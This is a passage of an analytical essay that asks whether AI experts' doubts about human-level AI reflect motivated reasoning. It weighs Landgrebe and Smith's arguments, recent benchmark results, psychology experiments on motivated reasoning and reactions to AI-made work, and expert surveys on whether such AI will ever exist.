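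Their formal argument depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters, who writes on economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Across many players, average wealth grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about half the rounds and so loses about 5 percent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, the expected average is roughly 130 times the starting sum because of a few very lucky players, while the typical player has about half a percent of her money left.

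Machine learning usually relies on the assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith think that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic and constantly violate this assumption, so good results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

They are right that there is no guarantee, but it doesn't follow that the system will fail. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a program of a few lines models it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example is simpler than the systems they have in mind, which in their view lack its recurrent patterns. But then their argument depends on the absence of those patterns rather than on non-ergodicity.

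People also have only the past to learn from, yet they cope. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But childhood and schooling seem to be years of preparation. If brains can learn enough from the past to deal with the future, then the world is regular enough for at least one kind of physical system to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith need a separate reason to think that a computer cannot do the same.

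### Must a capable machine model a brain?

Critics of Landgrebe and Smith reply that the goal of AGI is to do what a brain does, and that copying the brain is only one way to try. Landgrebe and Smith answer that intelligent behaviour requires all the processes of the living system to function, and they point out that illness and intoxicating drugs impair thinking by disturbing only some of them. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but it doesn't rule out a system built differently that does the same work, just as a petrol car's need for fuel doesn't rule out electric cars.

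AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, illustrates the reply. It learned to make these predictions from known structures and does not follow every atom through the physical process of folding. Biologists find its predictions useful. Landgrebe and Smith would call this a partial model, and they accept that computers can run partial models of complex systems. But human-level AI may need only enough good partial models, and Landgrebe and Smith have not shown how many would be too many to build.

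The computer scientist Lance Fortnow argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026) that training data often come from very complex sources, and that learning systems handle this complexity by working with probabilities they can compute. Similarly, a weather forecaster can give a 70 percent chance of rain without tracking every molecule of air.

Landgrebe and Smith have a better case against copying a brain exactly. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that applying it to a brain would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything around them. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will duplicate a particular person particle by particle. But every child's brain starts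 in a different microscopic state, and nearly all children learn to talk and reason, so intelligence can't depend on getting all those details right.

They are also right about the limits of a theorem that enthusiasts sometimes cite. According to the theorem, a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. This guarantees that suitable settings for the network exist, not that training will find them. Their argument therefore depends on much the same question as van Rooij's, which is how much a machine can learn from a feasible amount of experience, and neither argument shows that it is too little.

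Landgrebe and Smith promise AI "without fear" in their book's subtitle, but this may describe a comfort they found in their conclusion rather than their reason for reaching it. Fear could have been a motive, since machines that can never match us cannot take over. However, they had already applied a version of their reasoning to language in a 2021 article, before ChatGPT made that prospect vivid to most people.

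### The case against language models

A language model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt that this will produce human-level AI, as do many AI researchers.

LeCun argues that intelligence requires a world model, an internal picture of how things work that lets a system predict the effects of its actions, and that language models lack one. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still considered them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Guerzhoy interprets the argument as a claim about learning. A large network could in principle contain a world model, so the question is whether it can acquire one from text alone. If it can't, engineers might still train it on video or let it act in the world. LeCun's 2022 paper on the subject is titled "A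 Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", which suggests he thought there was a path.

In a lecture at the Royal Society in London in October 2025, Marcus argued that the case for scaling up data and computing power rests on an observed trend, not a law of nature. He thought the trend was already fading, and cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as disappointments. He had predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming, and many users complained when it came out.

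His deeper objection is that these systems often fail when a task differs from those in their training, a weakness he says he first described in 1998. He gave examples of models that could not label the parts of an elephant or drew five hands when asked for three. Brockman agrees that current models are "very jagged", superhuman at some tasks and poor at some that people find easy. They disagree about whether the weak spots will disappear. Brockman described an engineer whose model could not handle difficult systems work until a new version turned his design document into working code. Brockman sells these models, so he is not a neutral source, but his example is a fair reason not to assume that one generation's errors are permanent.

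Arithmetic allows a more systematic test, in which researchers train a network on sums with a limited number of digits and then give it longer ones. A child who understands column addition can do the longer sums too, though she may make mistakes. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) surveys experiments of this kind and reports major advances but never perfect success, even when the researchers simplified the task. The paper treats this as a sign that learning from statistics alone is not enough for general intelligence. But a model that can write and run a short program doesn't need to do long sums itself. Whether this answers the objection depends on whether the program counts as part of the model.

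Marcus would probably say that it concedes the point. He holds that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, and he wants engineers to combine different methods likewise. AlphaFold 3 is his favourite AI system because it does one job extremely well. He has suggested that AGI might not be the right goal "at least right now", which is advice about priorities. Neither he nor LeCun claims that machines cannot reach human level, so pointing out that the brain is a physical machine does not answer them. If engineers reached human level by adding world models or reasoning modules to language models, both men could say with some justification that they had been right.

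### Predictions and test results

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests that are continually renewed, because machines cannot cope with sequences that were not in their training. They add that such tests must also be hard to optimize for.

They have good reasons for wanting such tests. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in published software. The best systems scored close to 80 percent, but OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions, presumably because the models had seen them in training. Leading models scored only about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, which includes software that was never public, when it was released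 in 2025.

Landgrebe and Smith use these results mainly to argue that the scores overstated what models can do. Memorized solutions do inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct code, which made models look worse than they are. SWE-bench Pro also has longer and harder tasks, as they acknowledge, so its low scores are only partly due to new material.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to the kind of test they ask for. It puts a system into small, unfamiliar games without explaining the rules, and the foundation measures official scores on games it has not published. People can solve all the games, but the best AI score at release was 0.50 percent. By 24 July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 percent, and on 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*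 (2026).

The foundation obtained the last figure with its standard test software, which is the same for every company's model. With software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available, Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day. The higher figure is the relevant one for the claim that no machine can cope with unfamiliar games, because the software is part of the machine. The lower figure is fairer for judging whether a language model can do it unaided, and it is still far above what models managed six months earlier.

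This is evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, but it is not decisive. The games were new to the model, but developers had half a year to prepare for games of this kind, and the foundation did not keep replacing the test, as Landgrebe and Smith require. They also accept that models make modest progress on such evaluations, and do not say how much progress would contradict their theory.

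FrontierMath Tier 4 tests a different ability, solving research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI, a research institute, launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the set with a corrected version of 43 problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the new version in September and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two percentages come from different sets, but the corrections alone could hardly explain such a large rise. So Marcus was premature if he took the disappointing models of 2025 to show that progress was running out, though we cannot tell from these scores how much of the later progress came from scaling and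 how much from other methods.

A high score on either test leaves much about a system's abilities unknown. People chose the FrontierMath problems knowing they had definite answers, whereas a working mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth asking. The ARC games are small and self-contained, and a system that masters them may still be unreliable in a job that lasts for months and involves other people. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim Astra is AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues could rightly add that neither test measures whether a machine behaves like a person.

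In their October 2026 article, Landgrebe and Smith discuss neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath, although the September results bear more directly on their prediction than the older tests they criticize. A motivated reasoner might well choose to attack the weaker evidence, but we can infer little about their motives from the omission alone, because the results were only about a month old and authors often finish most of an article long before it appears. Their response now that the results are well known will be better evidence of their motives.

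## Do experiments find motivated reasoning, and do they reach beliefs about AI?

Psychologists can test for motivated reasoning in the laboratory by varying what people have at stake in a belief, though they can't do this for Landgrebe and Smith's article. Their experiments show that people examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, but much of this difference could come from what people already believed. A few newer experiments rule out that explanation and still find an effect of motive, at least where politics, self-image or personal danger is involved. Experiments on AI show that people value machine-made work less and adjust their ideas of what makes us human, but they don't show that researchers call human-level AI impossible because they fear it.

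### Unwelcome medical results

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez reported an experiment in which they claimed to be testing people for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited. Some had been told that the strip would change colour if they were healthy, others that it would change if they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed, which was bad news for the first group and good news for the second.

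The people who got bad news took about half a minute longer to decide that the test was finished. About half of them repeated the test or checked the result in some other way, unprompted, compared with fewer than one in five of the others. In another experiment, people with an unfavourable result rated the test as less accurate and recalled more recent irregularities in their lives that might have affected it.

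Ditto and Lopez found the same pattern when people judged someone else. Participants turned over cards with information about a student's intelligence, most of it unfavorable, and could stop when they had made up their minds. According to Decision Science News, those who liked the student kept turning cards, hoping to find something favorable, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

A doubter who asks for another benchmark each time a machine passes the last one behaves rather like the participants who retested themselves. But taking longer to accept bad news is different from refusing to accept it, and claiming that AI is impossible is closer to refusing. The participants also had a reason to retest besides fear, since a young person who feels well has little reason to expect a dangerous deficiency, and a surprising result is worth checking whether or not it is frightening. The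 experiment alone therefore can't show how much of the extra checking came from fear.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

The closest experimental model for avoidance of consequences is a study of political beliefs, *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014), which suggested that people often doubt a problem because they dislike the solutions that usually come with it. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014).

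They tested this in four studies, three on the environment and one on crime. In one of the environmental studies, Republicans and Democrats read the same scientific statement, that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit during the century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and others about one based on the free market and green technology. Among Republicans, 22 percent of those who read about the regulatory remedy accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55 percent of those who read about the market remedy. The remedy made no difference among Democrats.

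In the study of crime, people who favoured gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the suggested remedy was to loosen gun laws. Solution aversion is therefore not limited to conservatives or to people who distrust science.

A similar experiment about AI would be easy to design. Two groups of researchers would read the same evidence that human-level AI is feasible. One group would then read that governments should respond by banning large training runs, and the other that governments should pay for more research. If the first group found the evidence less convincing, it would be responding as Campbell and Kay's Republicans did. Enthusiasts could show the reverse effect, since researchers whose laboratories would receive the money have a reason to find the evidence more convincing.

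Campbell and Kay changed what people stood to lose while holding the scientific statement constant, which is an advantage over most designs. But the proposed remedy can also change what readers think of the writer. A Republican who sees a scientific claim next to a call for a carbon tax may suspect that a political opponent is exaggerating, and may trust the writer more if the proposal is a market solution. Some participants may also have understated their belief in warming to express opposition to the tax, which they could do without consequence in an anonymous survey.

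These participants also answered a different kind of question from the one that divides AI researchers. They estimated how far temperatures would rise, and most of them relied on other people's expertise on the subject. A researcher who calls human-level AI impossible is denying that something can happen at all, usually after years of thinking about it. The effect could be weaker for her because she has more evidence of her own, or stronger because the remedy might end her career.

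### Two honest readers of one source

A motive is hard to detect because people with different starting beliefs should respond differently to the same evidence, as James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 about research on climate opinion. Someone who rejects a climate report may be defending her politics, or she may want the truth but distrust the people who wrote it. In many experiments, she would give the same answers either way.

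A small calculation shows how large the difference can be without any motive. Suppose a source is equally likely to be reliable, meaning it is right 90 percent of the time, or random, meaning its statements are no better than coin tosses. The source states that human-level AI is possible. One reader had previously given this a probability of 90 percent, and another 10 percent. How likely should each reader now think it is that the source is reliable?

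If p is the reader's belief beforehand, a reliable source would call AI possible with probability

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

because it is right nine times in ten if AI is possible and wrong one time in ten if it isn't. A random source would call AI possible with probability 0.5. Since each sort of source was equally likely at the start, the probability that this one is reliable is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

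- For the believer, the first number is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the answer is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5) = 0.62.
- For the doubter, it is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the answer is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5) = 0.26.

Neither reader has a motive, and both have the same information about the source and follow the rules of probability. Yet one ends up trusting the source and the other dismisses it as probably random. If the source had called human-level AI impossible, the two figures would have been swapped. An observer who saw only the readers' conclusions might accuse either of them of believing whatever suits him.

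The readers also change their estimates about AI. By the same method, the believer's confidence rises from 90 to about 95 percent, and the doubter's from 10 to about 21 percent. The doubter moves towards the source's view even while becoming more suspicious of the source. This suggests it is better to ask someone who dismisses a new result whether it has changed her estimate at all. But a small change is easy to miss, particularly in someone who only answers "possible" or "impossible".

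Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the same difficulty affects the two most common experimental designs. In "Outcome Switching", everyone reads about the same research methods, but the conclusion suits some people's politics and conflicts with others'. In "Party Cues", everyone reads the same information, but it comes from either a party they favor or one they oppose. To attribute the result to motive, experimenters have to assume that changing the conclusion or the party affects reasoning only through motive. But the change also affects how well the information fits what people already believed, or how much they trust its source, and either could affect their judgment.

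The two readers above would look biased in an Outcome Switching experiment. The doubter would give the source 0.62 if it reached one conclusion and 0.26 if it reached the other, even though its methods were the same. Doubters who would have trusted a benchmark more if the machines had failed may only be reasoning in the same way.

A great deal of evidence depends on such designs. In 2019, Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants in total, in which liberals and conservatives judged otherwise similar information that favoured or offended their politics. Both groups preferred the congenial information, by almost the same amount. The overall correlation was about 0.25, a modest effect by the standards of psychology. With so many experiments, the pattern is very unlikely to be a fluke, but combining them doesn't show how much of it comes from motive, because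 they share the same ambiguity.

An experiment that measures only how people respond to new evidence can also miss a motive that shaped their beliefs earlier. This favours critics who accuse AI doubters of motivated reasoning. One person might give human-level AI a probability of 10 percent because she has studied the subject, and another might give it 10 percent because the idea frightens him. If both respond to the next piece of evidence in the same way, the experiment would find no motive in either of them, though his starting belief came from fear.

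### Separating wishes from expectations

The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment in which prior beliefs should make no difference. He asked about a thousand Americans factual questions on subjects such as crime, immigration, income mobility and climate change. Each person gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message was equally likely to come from a source that always told the truth or one that always told a falsehood, and participants estimated the probability that it came from the truthful one.

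The right answer is 50 percent, whatever the message. Suppose someone's estimate is 40, and she thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below it. The message "higher than 40" is then as likely to be false as true, so she learns nothing about the source from it. A Republican and a Democrat may start from very different estimates, but each should still answer 50 percent.

On average, participants rated the source as about nine percentage points more likely to be truthful when its message supported their party's view than when it contradicted that view. They also put more trust in favorable messages about their own performance on the questions. Since the message gave no information about the source, motive explains these differences better than prior beliefs do. However, the method relies on people stating their real midpoint. Someone who writes 40 but privately expects something nearer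 50 would have a reason other than motive to trust "higher than 40".

The nine-point effect is real but small. It could sway someone undecided about a source, but could hardly convince someone who found human-level AI likely that it is impossible. Such a bias might have a larger effect if repeated over many judgments.

Thaler's method would be awkward to apply directly to the possibility of AI. An experimenter could ask people for the year by which they think human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving, but nobody knows the correct answer, and people who think it will probably never arrive could not name one. It would be easier to ask about checkable facts, such as a new model's score on a test. If doubters more readily believed a source that told them the score was lower than their guess, and enthusiasts more readily believed one that told them it was higher, both groups would be showing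 motivated reasoning.

Thaler also tested whether people trust good news more than bad news on questions that do not involve politics or self-image, such as cancer survival, infant mortality and other people's happiness. He found no such tendency, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as the one for politics and performance.

In Thaler's experiment, party loyalty and pride distorted people's judgment, while dislike of a bleak fact about the world did not. This fits poorly with the theory that people reject superintelligence simply because the prospect is dreadful, and better with the theory that they are protecting their identity. But the facts he asked about mostly concerned other people, whereas a superintelligence might threaten the person forming the belief.

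People do seem to think wishfully about personal danger. In "Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking" (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock. People were less likely to identify a pattern correctly when they knew it could lead to a shock, even though the mistake gave them a moment of comfort and did not protect them. The effect was larger when the patterns were ambiguous, and higher payments for correct answers did not significantly reduce it.

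This is the best laboratory support for the suspicion that fear can make people deny what is in front of them. Wishful thinking should be easier about the future of AI, because the evidence is far more ambiguous than a pattern on a screen and a forecaster may wait decades to learn whether she was wrong. But the participants expected the shock within moments and had little time to think, while someone who writes a book about AI has years to notice a mistake and critics who will point it out.

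### Would experts be less biased?

A well-known experiment suggested that training makes experts more prone to this sort of reasoning, although many people assume it protects them. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of numbers and asked what it showed. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers were more often right. When the same numbers were about gun control, being good with numbers helped much less if the correct answer did not suit people's politics than if it did, apparently because they used their skill selectively.

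Later work has not supported the idea that skill makes the bias worse. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. In two earlier studies, reported in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand gave people informative but imperfect hints about political facts and compared the change in their beliefs with the change probability theory required. People who thought more analytically came closer to the correct answer, and there was little evidence that they were more politically biased.

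Analytic skill is only part of expertise, and it may not help someone who is proud of her own judgment. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that ordinary people often relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people, and this made their forecasts less accurate. The reason could be identity protection, since a good algorithm threatens a forecaster's standing. It could also be overconfidence, since someone who trusts her own forecast too much will neglect advice from any source.

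Of the people studied in this research, these forecasters most resemble the researchers whom Russell accused, but the resemblance is weak. They ignored a machine's advice about a particular number, but did not claim that no machine could ever forecast as well as they do. Another difference is that many AI researchers have reason to be proud when a machine does well.

Hostility may matter more than training. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* describes experiments on the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, that try to separate directional goals from confounding factors. The experiments vary the strength of the evidence because Kunda and others expected ambiguous evidence to leave more room for bias. They also test whether partisans who correct their factual beliefs about the law keep their attitude to it or to Obama. According to the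 title, partisans could be persuaded, but less easily in a hostile setting.

Debates about AI involve a lot of ambiguous evidence and a fair amount of hostility. A doubter may accept that a machine scored 97 percent on a mathematics test without changing her view of machine intelligence, just as a partisan may accept a fact about a law and still dislike the law. If hostility has the same effect here, accusing doubters of denial may make them less willing to consider the evidence.

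### Moving the line around what is human

Experiments on reactions to AI have mostly looked for identity protection. In a series published in 2023, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin sorted human attributes into two groups. People thought AI could share some, such as using logic, doing computations and remembering things, and thought others were distinctively human, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love. Some participants read an article about advances in AI, while others read about an unrelated topic, such as the remarkable abilities of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than the others did.

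Turing expected people who prized thinking to resist the idea of thinking machines. Santoro and Monin's participants kept people special in another way, by giving more weight to the things machines could not do. Someone who defines intelligence in the same way, so that it always includes whatever machines still lack, can go on denying that machines are intelligent however capable they become.

But the participants were rating what is essential to people, not estimating what machines will be able to do. They may have accepted everything the article claimed about AI. The change could also come from comparing people with machines, without any threat. After reading about a machine that reasons and remembers, participants would know that these abilities don't set people apart, and they may have taken "essential to being human" to mean "what sets people apart". To show that the threat was responsible,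 an experimenter would have to vary the threat and the comparison separately.

Many people regard making art as one of the last abilities that only humans have. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, Kobe Millet and colleagues (2023) found that people liked the same artwork less, considered it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The effect was larger among people who believed that creativity is uniquely human, and the researchers concluded that people were defending a worldview in which humans are special.

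That conclusion runs into the identification problem. Someone who sincerely believes that only humans are creative should find a machine's picture less creative, even without a wish to protect humanity. An experiment could distinguish belief from motive by making some participants feel more secure about human worth before showing them the pictures. If the bias shrank while their beliefs about creativity stayed the same, a motive would be the better explanation.

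The effect is well established, whatever causes it. C. Blaine Horton and colleagues (2023) found it in six further experiments with 2,965 people. Participants valued a picture less when they thought AI had made it, even if they admitted they could not tell it from human work. They also rated human pictures as more creative when they saw them next to supposedly machine-made ones. A perfect copy of a painting also sells for less than the original. People value art partly for who made it and how much effort it took, so a lower rating need not mean they think less of the machine's ability.

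The same thing happens with sympathy. In nine studies published in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues gave 6,282 participants AI-written replies to emotional experiences the participants had described, and labelled some of the replies as human. People found those replies more empathic and more supportive. The difference was greatest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which a reader who thinks a machine has no feelings has good reason to discount. That reader is claiming that machines may act intelligently without understanding, and can still accept that a machine can write a comforting letter.

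A study of poetry comes closer to testing what people think AI can do. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people poems by famous poets and poems that ChatGPT had written in the same poets' styles. People correctly identified whether a human or a machine had written a poem only 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They were more likely to attribute the machine's poems to a person than the poets' poems. In a second experiment, participants rated poems lower when told that AI had written them, but they gave the machine's poems higher ratings overall.

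These people underestimated the machine, but probably not out of fear. Its poems were simpler and easier to follow, so non-experts tended to enjoy them more. If they also assumed that a person would write the better poem, they would attribute the poems they enjoyed to people. That is a plain error based on an outdated expectation, and telling them the result should do much to correct it.

### Other people's jobs

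Surveys have repeatedly found that people expect automation to affect others more than themselves. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 2,000 American adults in 2015, 65 percent expected that within fifty years robots and computers would do much of the work that humans then did, but 80 percent of workers expected their own job or profession to still exist in much the same form. In a larger Pew survey in December 2022, 62 percent thought AI would have a major impact on workers generally over the next twenty years, and 28 percent expected a major impact on themselves.

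The answers in the second survey are compatible, so they need not reflect self-deception. If 28 percent of workers face a major impact, that is a major impact on workers generally, and the rest can still be right about themselves. The first survey is harder to explain this way, because machines could not easily do much of the work that people now do while leaving four in five jobs largely as they are.

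People may also know more about their own work than about other people's. A teacher knows parts of her job that no job description mentions, but she may think an accountant just adds up figures, and the accountant may make the same mistake about teaching. Each would then expect the other's job to disappear first out of ignorance, even if neither was afraid. Researchers could examine this by asking people in many occupations to rate their own jobs and each other's, but outsiders' ratings would not be a neutral standard if they know too little about the work.

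The people in these surveys accepted that machines would become much more capable and doubted only the effect on themselves. That doubt, whatever its cause, differs from thinking that capable machines are impossible. If anything, it suggests that someone who fears for her job doesn't need to claim that such machines are impossible, because she can expect them to arrive and still regard her own work as an exception.

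Losing a job to a machine may also hurt people's pride less than critics of AI doubters assume. In 2019, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni reported that people generally preferred other workers to be replaced by humans rather than robots, but preferred robots when they imagined losing their own jobs. They found replacement by a robot less threatening to their self-worth, though they thought it worse for their economic future. Few people compare themselves with a robot as they would with a younger colleague. If researchers react the same way, being surpassed by a machine should hurt their self-esteem less than being surpassed by a human rival, which somewhat weakens Turing's explanation of why intellectuals resist the idea of thinking machines.

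### Do people disbelieve frightening news about AI?

Experiments with the public have mostly found that frightening information about AI persuades people. If fear commonly led to denial, such information should often fail to persuade them, or even make them more doubtful.

In three survey experiments, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the present and future effects of automation. She expected that workers underestimated the threat, and the information convinced them that automation endangered American jobs. It did not change their preferences on welfare, immigration or trade. This is roughly the opposite of solution aversion, since the workers accepted the problem but kept their views on what to do about it. However, Zhang didn't tell them that accepting the threat would commit them to a policy they hated, so they had less reason to reject the information.

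In three preregistered experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed a total of 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks throughout.

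These results are averages, so a warning might convince most people but provoke denial in a few, perhaps including those with the most to lose. Researchers who have built careers on AI have more at stake than survey participants who read headlines. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that denial is the normal human response to alarming claims about machines.

Fear may instead make people oppose the research. Kumar Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2016) showed participants a video of either a very humanlike robot or a more mechanical one. Among participants who had heard that such robots could outperform people at physical and mental tasks, those who saw the humanlike robot felt more threatened and supported robotics research less than those who saw the mechanical one. Paul Armer had worried about a similar reaction in colleagues who voted on laboratory budgets. People have more reason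 to oppose the research if they believe the robots are capable.

Doubt can also cause fear. Mengchen Dong and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people in twenty countries about AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and care workers. People were more afraid of AI in an occupation when they thought the work required qualities that AI lacked, such as sincerity or warmth. Someone who doubts that a machine can be fair has good reason to fear being tried by one. So when a survey finds that fearful people are also sceptical of AI's abilities, the scepticism may have come first. Finding out requires an experiment that changes one and measures the other.

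### What an experiment on AI researchers would need

An experiment to test Russell's accusation directly would combine parts of these designs. The participants would be AI researchers, including some who expect human-level AI soon and some who doubt that it is possible. The experimenter would first ask them for separate probabilities that human-level AI is possible in principle, that present methods can achieve it, and that it will arrive within twenty years. All participants would then read the same technical result. The experimenter would tell a randomly chosen half that a regulator planned to treat the result as grounds for halting their own line of research, and tell the other half that the regulator planned to take no action.

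The regulator's plan would have to come from someone other than the result's author, so that it did not change the researchers' opinion of the author. It would also have to convince people who know the field, which is difficult. If the threatened researchers found the result weaker and lowered their probabilities, their stakes would be the most likely cause. Researchers who expect human-level AI soon should take the same test with a different stake, such as funding that depends on the result being sound.

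The answers to the separate questions would matter as much as the size of the effect. A threatened researcher might give a later date for human-level AI without changing her view of whether it is possible. That result would support a charge of bias against people who say human-level AI is not coming soon, but not against people who say it is impossible.

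## What do surveys and changes of mind reveal about experts?

Few AI experts say human-level AI will never exist. In polls about machines that can do most human jobs or most intellectual tasks, only about 1 to 4 percent said such machines would never exist. The share has been much higher in polls about superintelligence or "every other aspect of human intelligence". None of these polls measured whether the doubts came from wishes or fears. Douglas Hofstadter and Geoffrey Hinton were the most famous experts to change their minds in 2023, but their cases are weaker evidence of denial than they look, because both had already thought human-level AI was possible and had just expected it much later.

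### How many say "never"?

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a poll of four groups, taken in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI society, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people asked, 170 replied. They gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability of a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

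Müller and Bostrom also obtained unpublished votes from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that many prominent AI researchers attended. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a member of the AI100 panel, asked the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, when we would achieve superintelligence. He reported in *MIT Technology Review* that 80 of the 193 Fellows answered. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 published researchers about AGI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

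| Respondents | What they judged | "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| AI@50 audience, 2006 (123 votes) | Machines simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" | 41% |
| AI@50 audience, 2006 (89 votes) | We understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 21% |
| AI@50 audience, 2006 (110 votes) | We understand the brain's architecture well enough to do so | 14% |
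| Four expert groups, 2012–13 (170) | A 90% probability of a machine that can do most professions | 16.5% |
| The same groups | A 50% probability of it | 4.1% |
| The same groups | A 10% probability of it | 1.2% |
| AAAI Fellows, 2016 (80) | Superintelligence | 25% |
| Published researchers, 2026 (103) | AGI | 3.9% |

The AI@50 audience answered three questions very differently on the same day. "Every other aspect of human intelligence" may include feeling and consciousness, so some of the 41 percent may have expected machines to do every job without understanding any of it. The other two questions were about what people will learn about the brain, and someone could answer "never" to both and still expect engineers to build an intelligent machine that works differently from the brain.

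Müller and Bostrom's survey asked experts by what year the probability of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Only the 1.2 percent (two people) who answered "never" for 10 percent came close to claiming that AI is impossible. The 16.5 percent who answered "never" for 90 percent should not be reported as having considered AI impossible, because someone could give that answer and still think such a machine more likely than not.

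One result in the same survey suggests that a single tick is poor evidence of a considered belief. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to such a machine, 17.8 percent of respondents, or about thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". But when asked by what year such a machine would have a 10 percent chance of existing, only two people ticked "never". Unless they skipped this later question, most of the thirty gave a date for a machine they had said no method would help to build.

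The 25 percent who answered "never" in Etzioni's survey are the best evidence that a substantial minority of eminent AI researchers once thought superintelligence was impossible. We can't infer from their answers how many of them also ruled out machines that merely equal people. Another two-thirds chose "more than 25 years", the longest option apart from "never". One Fellow commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never", a view that a survey offering only "soon" and "never" could not have recorded accurately.

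The Cybernews figure of 3.9 percent is recent, but it represents four of 103 respondents, and a media outlet ran the poll. Nearly six times as many thought AGI already existed.

### Who did not answer

Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote lecture at the philosophy conference, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote. If other doubters felt the same way, the survey undercounted them. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. They saw no sign in these that people who hadn't replied were more doubtful, but three answers are too few to settle the question.

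Whom a survey asks may matter more. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the most cited AI authors, while 72 came from the AGI conferences. People who attend a conference on building general intelligence are unlikely to think it impossible. They also had the highest response rate, 65 percent, compared with 29 percent for the most cited authors. Still, the two groups' median dates for a 50 percent chance were only ten years apart, at 2040 and 2050.

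### A series with no room for "never"

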